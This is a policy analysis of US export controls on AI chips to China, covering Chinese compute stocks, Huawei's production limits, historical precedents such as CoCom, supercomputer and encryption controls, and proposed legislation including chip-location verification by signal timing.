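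China's total has kept growing. In October 2026 IFP put it at 4.6 million H100e and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, with rented capacity rising from 1 million to 2.8 million, according to the Russian news report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026). That forecast implies growth of about 1.9 times in a year, slower than the world's recent growth of 2.6 times in a year reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. IFP also made its forecast before Washington restricted remote access in November.

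### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Analysts calculate H100e from a chip's peak arithmetic speed, so the measure undervalues chips suited to inference, such as the H20. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e. But an H20's memory is about a fifth faster than an H100's, so by memory speed they equal nearly 1.8 million H100s. China's shortage of capacity for serving users was therefore much smaller than the H100e total suggests.

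The same correction also helps the United States. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its raw computing power did, because newer systems have better memory and connections. American companies own most of those systems.

Networking matters when many chips share a task. In Nvidia's standard rack, 72 chips all exchange data at full speed. Huawei is preparing a system of 8,192 chips, but data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive product, though Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this one will work. American officials approved the H200 partly because Huawei offered systems of similar power, and that reasoning had some technical support. But even good systems will not relieve a chip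 shortage if Huawei cannot build enough of them.

Software can also limit how much of a chip's rated speed is usable. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chips can come closer to their rated speed on simpler work. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which DeepSeek got about 60 per cent of an H100's performance from the Ascend 910C, or roughly 80 per cent of the 910C's theoretical maximum.

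### Why Huawei could not fill the gap

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million in 2026, and its chips are much more powerful. Measured in computing power, Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's will equal 23 million, which puts Huawei's at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6 per cent. IFP's estimate, which Feith cites, is lower, at 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

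The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026, and estimates that year's production as follows.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
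|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one in six Huawei chips will use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only that memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei in 2028 would raise that share to about 11 per cent and cost more than $40 billion.

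Manufacturing equipment is the other main limit. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does with the process for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei could compensate with larger processors, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. For the Ascend 950, Huawei instead shrank each of the two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres to 400. Epoch AI thinks it did so because TSMC had made many of the earlier dies, while SMIC, which has to discard a larger share of its output, would have to make most of the new ones.

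Huawei may progress faster than expected. According to ServerNews, Huawei said in September 2026 that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. But an earlier launch does not give Huawei more memory. Even under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

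### How much the controls kept out

A rough calculation suggests how many chips Nvidia might have sold China without the controls. China provided 19 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the A800 and H800 were legal, according to Epoch AI. The Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped elsewhere by October 2025 come to about 11.5 million H100e, counting each Blackwell as 2.5. Nvidia had also legally sold China about 0.4 million. If China had received 19 per cent of the combined total, it would have had

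0.19 × 11.9 million ≈ 2.3 million H100e

This is about 1.8 million more than it bought. ChinaTalk's median estimates of smuggled and rented capacity total nearly 1.5 million, so Chinese companies may have recovered about four-fifths of the loss. The ranges around those estimates imply a recovery of anywhere from less than half of the loss to all of it. Companies such as ByteDance might have rented capacity abroad even without any controls, in which case the controls denied China more than this calculation suggests. The calculation also leaves out the chips that Chinese factories could have made with better equipment and memory.

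By this measure, the restrictions on chip sales had denied China much less computing power than officials intended, largely because BIS had not restricted rentals and had enforced its other rules weakly. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory had done more to keep China dependent on foreign chips.

### What the approved chips would have added

By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese-linked buyers. Counting each one as an H100, which slightly understates the AMD chips among them, full delivery would have had these effects:

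| Existing stock | H100e | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inside China, end of 2025 | 1.8 million | 48 per cent |
| Including rented chips, end of 2025 | 2.8 million | 31 per cent |
| IFP's total, October 2026 | 4.6 million | 19 per cent |

BIS had approved about as much computing power in six months as Huawei was expected to produce in all of 2026. The 150,000 chips approved for Tencent alone had nearly twice the capacity of Horinger. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that 3 million H200s, somewhat fewer than Nvidia and AMD had requested, would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

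These sales would have taken little business from Huawei at first, because a shortage of memory, rather than a lack of customers, was limiting its production. That weakens the argument that selling American chips would mainly take business from Huawei. IFP also estimated that Chinese laboratories with H200s could build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50 per cent higher cost.

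### What developers say and how far their models trail

The production figures support earlier complaints of shortages from DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Tencent's Wang Qi. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage, which is worst at start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

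Some Chinese developers now report success with domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's hardware. If Meituan's chips were as fast as the Ascend 910C, the cluster had about 38,000 H100e, enough to train a large model but only about a thirtieth of Colossus 2.

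Estimates of how far Chinese models trail depend on the measure. IFP put the lag at about 6.5 months in October 2026. Futurism reported Stanford's finding that in March the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in rankings of model quality. Ahmed warned in November that the lag could reach nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

Chinese laboratories achieved this short lag using more than the computing power that the controls were meant to leave them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes their progress to smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. The short lag therefore partly reflects gaps in the rules and weak enforcement, and does not necessarily show that the controls had failed.

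The lag also depends on how each country divides its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If one Chinese laboratory had used half of the 2.8 million H100e available to China at the end of 2025, it would have had about 7 per cent of the world's total, which is within the range estimated for OpenAI. China could thus narrow the gap between the two countries' best models without obtaining more chips. Comparing the best models also does not show how many customers each country can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run.

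### Whether the controls had failed technically

The controls would have failed technically if China had matched American chip production, or if its laboratories had kept pace while the controls were seriously enforced. China had not matched American production when Washington approved exports of the H200. Chinese chips provided less than 5 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and Huawei's output in 2026 is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

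The laboratories' progress is harder to judge, because no one has seen how they perform without large-scale renting and smuggling. The deadline for unlicensed rentals, 17 February 2027, could begin to provide that evidence if BIS enforces it and reduces smuggling. If Chinese models then stayed within about seven months of the American frontier for a year or two, without large imports of H200s or continued copying of American models, the case that the controls had failed technically would be much stronger.

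## Whether earlier technology controls failed politically first

The AI chip controls are four years old, and nobody yet knows how they will end. Several older controls have ended or been substantially relaxed, so they offer a rough test of the claim that controls fail politically before they fail technically. The test depends on who wanted each control loosened, when governments loosened it, and whether the target could by then get the technology elsewhere.

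### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. The members, eventually 17 of them, met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods such as computers and metalworking machines. They never signed a treaty, and any member could ask for permission to sell a listed item with little military use.

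*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how requests for exceptions weakened the embargo. In the 1970s, when Washington and Moscow were trying to improve relations, there were thousands of exceptions each year. As the United States asked for more, its allies did too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

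The Soviet Union could not match much of this technology at home, and by the early 1980s it had about a thousand KGB agents trying to steal it. The US Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Western governments therefore still had a lead to protect when they relaxed the embargo, but that does not prove the embargo had produced it. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to Soviet central planning, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to adopt new methods.

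The most notorious breach began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold a Soviet trading organisation four milling machines for $17.4 million. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied computers to control them. The machines could cut ship propellers 30 feet across by moving along nine axes at once. CoCom banned exports of machines with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that these had only two, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). It sold four more machines in 1983. Better propellers made Soviet submarines much harder to track.

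Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules. The Soviet Union could choose between suppliers only because CoCom members were not enforcing their own embargo. Japan and Norway later recognised that their legal penalties had been too weak, according to a document released by the CIA. The sale is therefore better evidence that governments neglected the control than that the control could not work.

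The scandal changed the politics of the embargo. In January 1987 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that export controls cost the American economy 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year, as Multinational Monitor (1987) reported. Within months Congress learned of the Toshiba sale, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 for a ban on Toshiba imports. American companies that feared losing millions joined Toshiba in opposing the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987). Japan and Norway strengthened their controls.

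Politicians could also keep a control in place after it had stopped working. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in shops. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop both foreign and American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told their companies to ignore the order. The American construction machinery maker Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85 per cent in 1978 to about 15 per cent in 1984. Multinational Monitor reported that Komatsu, a Japanese competitor, gained most of the share Caterpillar lost.

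Lind and Mastanduno conclude from this history that governments find it hard to keep controls narrow. Legislators gain by demanding longer control lists, which anger allies, who then enforce them less. On this account, a control can fail politically because officials tighten it too much.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the members had failed to agree on which countries to target. Its closure is weak evidence of either kind of failure, because the embargo had lost its purpose.

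### Supercomputers

The United States also limited exports of powerful computers, using a measure much like the one it now uses for AI chips. The Commerce Department measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export computers above a set limit. The limits below applied to countries such as China and Russia, and come from government audits and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

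| Date announced | Limit for civilian buyers, MTOPS | Limit for military buyers, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years. Faster computers explain part of this, but the last two increases alone raised the limit 6.8-fold in 16 months. At a rate of doubling every 18 months, computer speeds would have less than doubled in that time.

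The government justified the 1996 increase with a Stanford University study it had commissioned. The study concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found no empirical evidence for that conclusion. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) added that nobody had assessed what China or Russia could do with the machines.

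Foreign competition was also weak. Two of the three main Japanese manufacturers told GAO that they had sold nothing to China, Russia or the other countries in the same risk group. American manufacturers reported losing no sales in those countries to foreign rivals, according to GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls*. The government had relaxed the limit while the machines were still hard to get elsewhere. Computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million over 17 computers that had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

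By 2000 the technical case for relaxing the controls was much stronger. Engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, 2.5 times the limit of 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled single machines but not their parts. Many desktop computers on sale in 2004 would have exceeded the 1996 civilian limit, so the government could not have kept that limit for long. But clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that they did not provide the capabilities of a single powerful machine.

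Even so, the official reasons for the 2002 increase were weak. A computer industry group had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. President Bush then told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which approached 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only Unisys was making one when auditors contacted the ten companies. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it. Few sales were at risk, since the department had received only 16 applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more in 2001 and approved all but one.

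The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps, but replied that clustering had made the control unworkable anyway. The department may have been right, and if so, the government's decision was defensible even though its reasons were poorly supported.

Congress had tried to prevent such decisions with a 1997 law. It required the president to explain each increase in the control threshold for high-performance computers by reporting on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. The threshold rose each time even though GAO repeatedly found the explanations incomplete, including one from 1999 and another described in its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006).

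### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies could readily export mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies wanted to keep the limit so they could continue reading foreign messages.

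A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in under three days. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in

2⁴⁰ / (90 × 10⁹) ≈ 12 seconds

Foreign buyers did not have to accept the weak encryption that US export rules allowed. Programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption themselves or download it, as many did with the American program PGP after 1991. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

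Software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign encryption products, and civil liberties groups and many members of Congress supported them. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed exports of retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world, after a technical review. Industry pressure contributed to this change, but it succeeded only after the technology had spread, so the control failed technically before it failed politically. It still had some effect, because many foreigners used the weak versions of American web browsers that they already had, although a hostile government or careful criminal could easily find stronger encryption.

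### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 after misusing imported American and Canadian technology. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Its members later agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to most countries that kept some of their nuclear facilities closed to international inspection. The rule covered India, and most suppliers had refused to trade with it for about 15 years by the time the group considered exempting it.

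On 6 September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, according to Pacific Forum's *NSG Waiver for India*. The United States had proposed the exemption. The Diplomat's *Can India Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015) reported that France, Russia and Britain supported it for commercial reasons. Several smaller countries, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted stricter conditions. Any member could have blocked the exemption, but the Carnegie Endowment (2008) doubted that small states could resist for long when powerful ones expected large benefits. Supporters of the deal also had to persuade Congress, and ran what Warburg calls a "state-of-the-art lobbying campaign" to do so.

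The restrictions had failed to stop India from building nuclear weapons and its own reactors, but they still made it hard for India to buy uranium and large foreign reactors. The suppliers' exemption relaxed a control that was still working in this respect, so it was a political failure in that narrower sense.

Commercial lobbying may not have been the main cause. Matthew Kroenig found in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that states have usually given sensitive nuclear help for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an enemy's enemy, and that economic motives explain little. Matthew Fuhrmann reached a similar conclusion about civilian nuclear trade in *Atomic Assistance* (2012), although he also found that some suppliers were trying to secure oil. The Indian exemption fits these findings, because Washington wanted India as a partner against a rising China. The theory of concentrated interests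 is better at explaining why exporters supported the deal than why the American government proposed it.

The group survived, and in 2011 it tightened its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing, the technologies most useful for making bomb material. World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* noted complaints in India that this reversed part of the exemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) thought the need for consensus might also deter members from weakening the guidelines further, at least in the short term.

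### A regime that industry came to support

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, opposed strict limits for years. In 1986 it and other American producers began to support an international agreement, and in 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

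Scientific evidence of damage was one reason, but the companies' commercial position had also changed. They expected the United States to restrict CFCs whatever other countries did, so they preferred a treaty that bound their foreign rivals too. They could also make substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell in large quantities only if governments took CFCs off the market. A company that had invested in substitutes therefore stood to lose money if the rules weakened.

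Governments gave other countries reasons to join the agreement. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and in 1990 they agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries replace CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the parties turned the original cuts into a complete phase-out. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery.

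Nvidia also developed substitutes, the downgraded chips, but the chip controls did not make these more profitable than its best chips, which it could otherwise have sold to China. The protocol phased out a product everywhere, while the export controls deny chips to certain buyers and leave those buyers' domestic suppliers free to replace them.

### Comparing the cases

| Control | Who pressed to loosen it | When it loosened | Could the target get the technology elsewhere? | What gave way first |
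|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom's general embargo | Member governments and their exporters | 1970s | Partly, through theft and illegal sales | Politics |
| American pipeline sanctions | European governments and companies | 1982 | Yes, from Europe and Japan | Supply |
| Supercomputers, early increases | American computer makers | 1996 | Rarely | Politics |
| Supercomputers, later increases | American computer makers | 2000 to 2002 | Partly, by linking ordinary machines | Both together |
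| Encryption | Software companies and civil liberties groups | 2000 | Yes, from many countries | Technology |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | The United States, France, Russia and Britain | 2008 | Reactors and fuel only with difficulty | Politics |
| Montreal Protocol | CFC producers, until 1986 | Governments tightened it | Substitutes replaced the product | Neither |

Earlier controls tended to fail politically first when a few suppliers controlled something hard to copy. When buyers had many other sources, as with pipeline equipment and encryption, alternative supply or technology undermined the controls first. A control on a scarce product can work for years, which gives its opponents time to defeat it. Scarcity also makes each sale more valuable to the few companies that could supply the product, so they have more reason to oppose the control.

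By that reasoning, controls on AI chips should be more likely to fail politically than technically. Belfield notes that each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

### How much so few cases can prove

In three of the four export control systems in the table, political support failed first at some point. If half of all such controls failed politically first, a sample of four would include three or more of them by chance about 31 per cent of the time. The cases are also not a random sample, because historians and auditors write more about controls that caused a public quarrel than about those that lasted. For example, Congress has barred exports of the F-22 fighter since 1998, but the ban seldom appears in discussions of whether export controls work.

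Political and technical decline also cause each other. The Stanford study assumed that a computer became impossible to control after companies had sold it openly for two years, because old machines change hands and their makers lose track of them. If so, a government that stops requiring licences for a product soon creates the wide availability that seems to justify its decision. The process can also begin with technology. Clustering gave computer companies a better argument for higher limits, and the higher limits then spared foreign buyers from having to build clusters.

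The result also depends on what one thinks a control was for. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had failed by 2008 if its purpose was to keep India from building a bomb, but it was still working if its purpose was to penalize India for having built one.

### The closest case to AI chips

Of the earlier controls, those on supercomputers most resemble the AI chip controls. The Commerce Department ran both, set limits by theoretical speed, and sorted countries into tiers. American companies dominated both markets, and officials had to decide whether many weaker machines could replace a powerful one. In 2002 and 2026, the government chose a limit to fit particular products. It also struggled to find out what happened to exported machines. In January 2002, the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could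 visit.

The two cases differ in how easily China can obtain the parts. In the 1990s a laboratory could build a cluster from parts sold in shops for ordinary computers, and no government could have kept those parts from China. A Chinese laboratory that wants to combine weaker AI chips still has to obtain large numbers of specialised processors and enough fast memory. Officials therefore have less technical reason to abandon the chip controls than they had to abandon the computer controls in 2000.

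The commercial pressure is much greater, however. American companies filed only 16 applications to export the most powerful computers in 2001, whereas Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China millions of AI chips in the six months to May 2026. China is also a more capable target than the Soviet Union was. Lind and Mastanduno write that Chinese companies compete in world markets and quickly absorb the technology they obtain. Both scholars suspect that scarcity is making those companies more inventive. If they are right, relaxing the chip controls could do more lasting harm than CoCom's exceptions did, but keeping the controls would also delay China less.

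## Designing controls on computing power to withstand political and commercial pressure

By early December 2026 Congress was close to writing some of the chip controls into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders had not yet published the final text, and both houses and the president still had to approve it.

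| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Due to go into the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | Due to go into the defence bill |
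| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment in China | Due to go into the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit authority over remote access | Passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law |

Presidents are reluctant to veto the defence bill. Trump did so in December 2020, for reasons unrelated to chip controls, and Congress overrode him nine days later. Even a law passed this way can expire, go unenforced or accumulate exceptions.

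### What makes a reform last

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, traces what happened to several American reforms after they became law. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted. Congress closed the agency that had set fares and routes, so airlines had nowhere to seek their old protection, and they soon invested in networks that made sense only in an open market. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates, but it left in place the committees that grant them, and Congress soon began granting new ones.

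By this reasoning, chip controls should last longer if no single official can easily grant exceptions and if some companies have made investments that pay off only while the controls continue.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examined every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress is most likely to end or cut a programme when its party make-up differs greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme. The chip bills have some protection against this. Scott told a hearing on 3 December that the two parties were "of one mind" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026), and the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, backs all three bills bound for the defence bill.

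Protecting a policy from later politicians also has a drawback. Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that groups in power, knowing they may lose it, tie agencies down with detailed rules that their opponents cannot easily change, and that the agencies do their work less well as a result. If Congress had written the connection-speed test of October 2022 into law, BIS could not have dropped it a year later to stop sales of the A800 and H800.

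### Limits that a president cannot lift alone

A statutory limit is the most direct protection against a president who wants to trade a control away. Congress could avoid the problem Moe described by setting only a minimum level of restriction and letting BIS impose stricter controls.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give chip export controls some protection from political and commercial pressure. Senator Jim Banks, its Republican sponsor in the Senate, says it would write the administration's own policy into law, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months. For weaker chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify that sales would not reduce American supply, break rules on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. The act would therefore keep H200 sales lawful rather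 than restore the limits of October 2023.

An 18-month ban that began in late December 2026 would end in late June 2028, almost seven months before the next president takes office. Unless Congress renewed it, Trump could then offer Blackwell chips to China. A permanent ban would prevent this, but it would still cover chips long after they had become ordinary.

Exporters lose sales under a statutory limit, and presidents lose a bargaining tool. Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). A president can also decline to enforce a statute. Congress passed a law in April 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not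 to enforce it. A chipmaker might hesitate to rely on such an order, because a later administration could still prosecute the company for illegal exports.

**Congressional review.** The version of the act that Brian Mast introduced in the House in December 2025 relied more on reviewing individual licences. It borrowed a procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). The administration would notify Congress before approving advanced chips for China, Russia and four other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). It would also have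 ended existing authorisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*.

The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to block a sale against his wishes. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto and keep the licence in place. Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 1986, and to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in 2019. Reagan and Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override either president. The Trump administration had also used an emergency clause in 2019 to skip the review period for about $8 billion of sales.

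The arms procedure has more effect before the formal notice, when administrations consult senior members of the committees. Some members have held up sales for months by objecting at that stage, and a chip review could work similarly. Such a review would add at least a month to each sale and give great influence to a few committee leaders, whom companies would then try to win over. David Sacks opposed the House bill while he was White House AI adviser, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026), but the committee approved it.

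Congress could also require BIS to publish quarterly counts of the chips approved, refused and delivered. Mast had to use a special power to release the H200 licence records, six months after BIS had compiled them. Regular publication would cost little, though exporters would object to revealing their customers, and officials could weaken it by reporting late or classifying the details. It would show opponents of a sale what the government was about to do, which helps groups that cannot afford to follow every licence, but it would not block any sale.

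The Remote Access Security Act would settle doubts about whether BIS may regulate remote access. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the new rules into law, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The defence bill may do some of this without the act, since Faisal reports that it will include language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick. But a later administration could still repeal restrictions on remote access unless Congress also required BIS to impose them.

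### Help for a weak agency

BIS has too few people to check most exports, and a president who dislikes a control can keep the agency understaffed without changing any rule. Private auditors would make enforcement less dependent on the agency's staff. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent firms to inspect data centres, trace shipping documents and check that exporters know their customers. No such accreditation exists yet. An auditor could inspect a data centre by live video, telling its staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which would make it harder to substitute recorded or AI-generated footage. Language models could do much of the document review.

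Auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment testing a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

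A chip audit system could copy all three features. Data centre operators would object to the expense and to outsiders entering their buildings, and BIS could undo the system by letting companies choose their own auditors again. But auditing firms would have a reason to defend the controls, because they would profit from them.

Rewards for informants would use knowledge that BIS could never afford to collect. A large smuggling operation involves sales staff, shippers, technicians and accountants. If 20 people know about it and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

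1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a similar scheme for BIS in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act of 2025. At those rates, an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million penalty. Because many smugglers are foreign shell companies that never pay, the scheme would also need a fund for tips that stop shipments without leading to a penalty.

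Singapore's server fraud case began with an anonymous tip, so informants do come forward even without a reward. Companies would prefer employees to report problems internally first. The reward scheme's main weakness is that officials can ignore tips. The Commerce Department already suspected Megaspeed in 2024.

A dedicated source of money would make it harder for a president or Congress to underfund BIS. The 2018 export control law forbids fees on export licences, and relying on such fees would give BIS a reason to grant more licences. The duty on H200s creates the same incentive. A small charge on all advanced chips, wherever they were sold, would give BIS no reason to favour sales to China. A charge of $50 on each of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026 would raise about $295 million, roughly two-thirds of the budget requested for BIS for 2027. Chipmakers would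 oppose the charge, and Congress could later spend the money on something else.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, is meant to stop diversion. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Commerce would choose the mechanism, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists building inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves as options.

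The third option depends on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. The landmark then times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than

distance ≤ 200 × (t − p) / 2

where t is the time in milliseconds between question and answer, and p is the least time the chip needs to prepare its reply. The signal has to travel both ways, hence the division by two.

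Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds, and the chip needed at least 1 of those to produce it. The chip is at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 kilometres away. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 21 milliseconds. Cables do not run in straight lines, so the chip is probably much closer than 500 kilometres.

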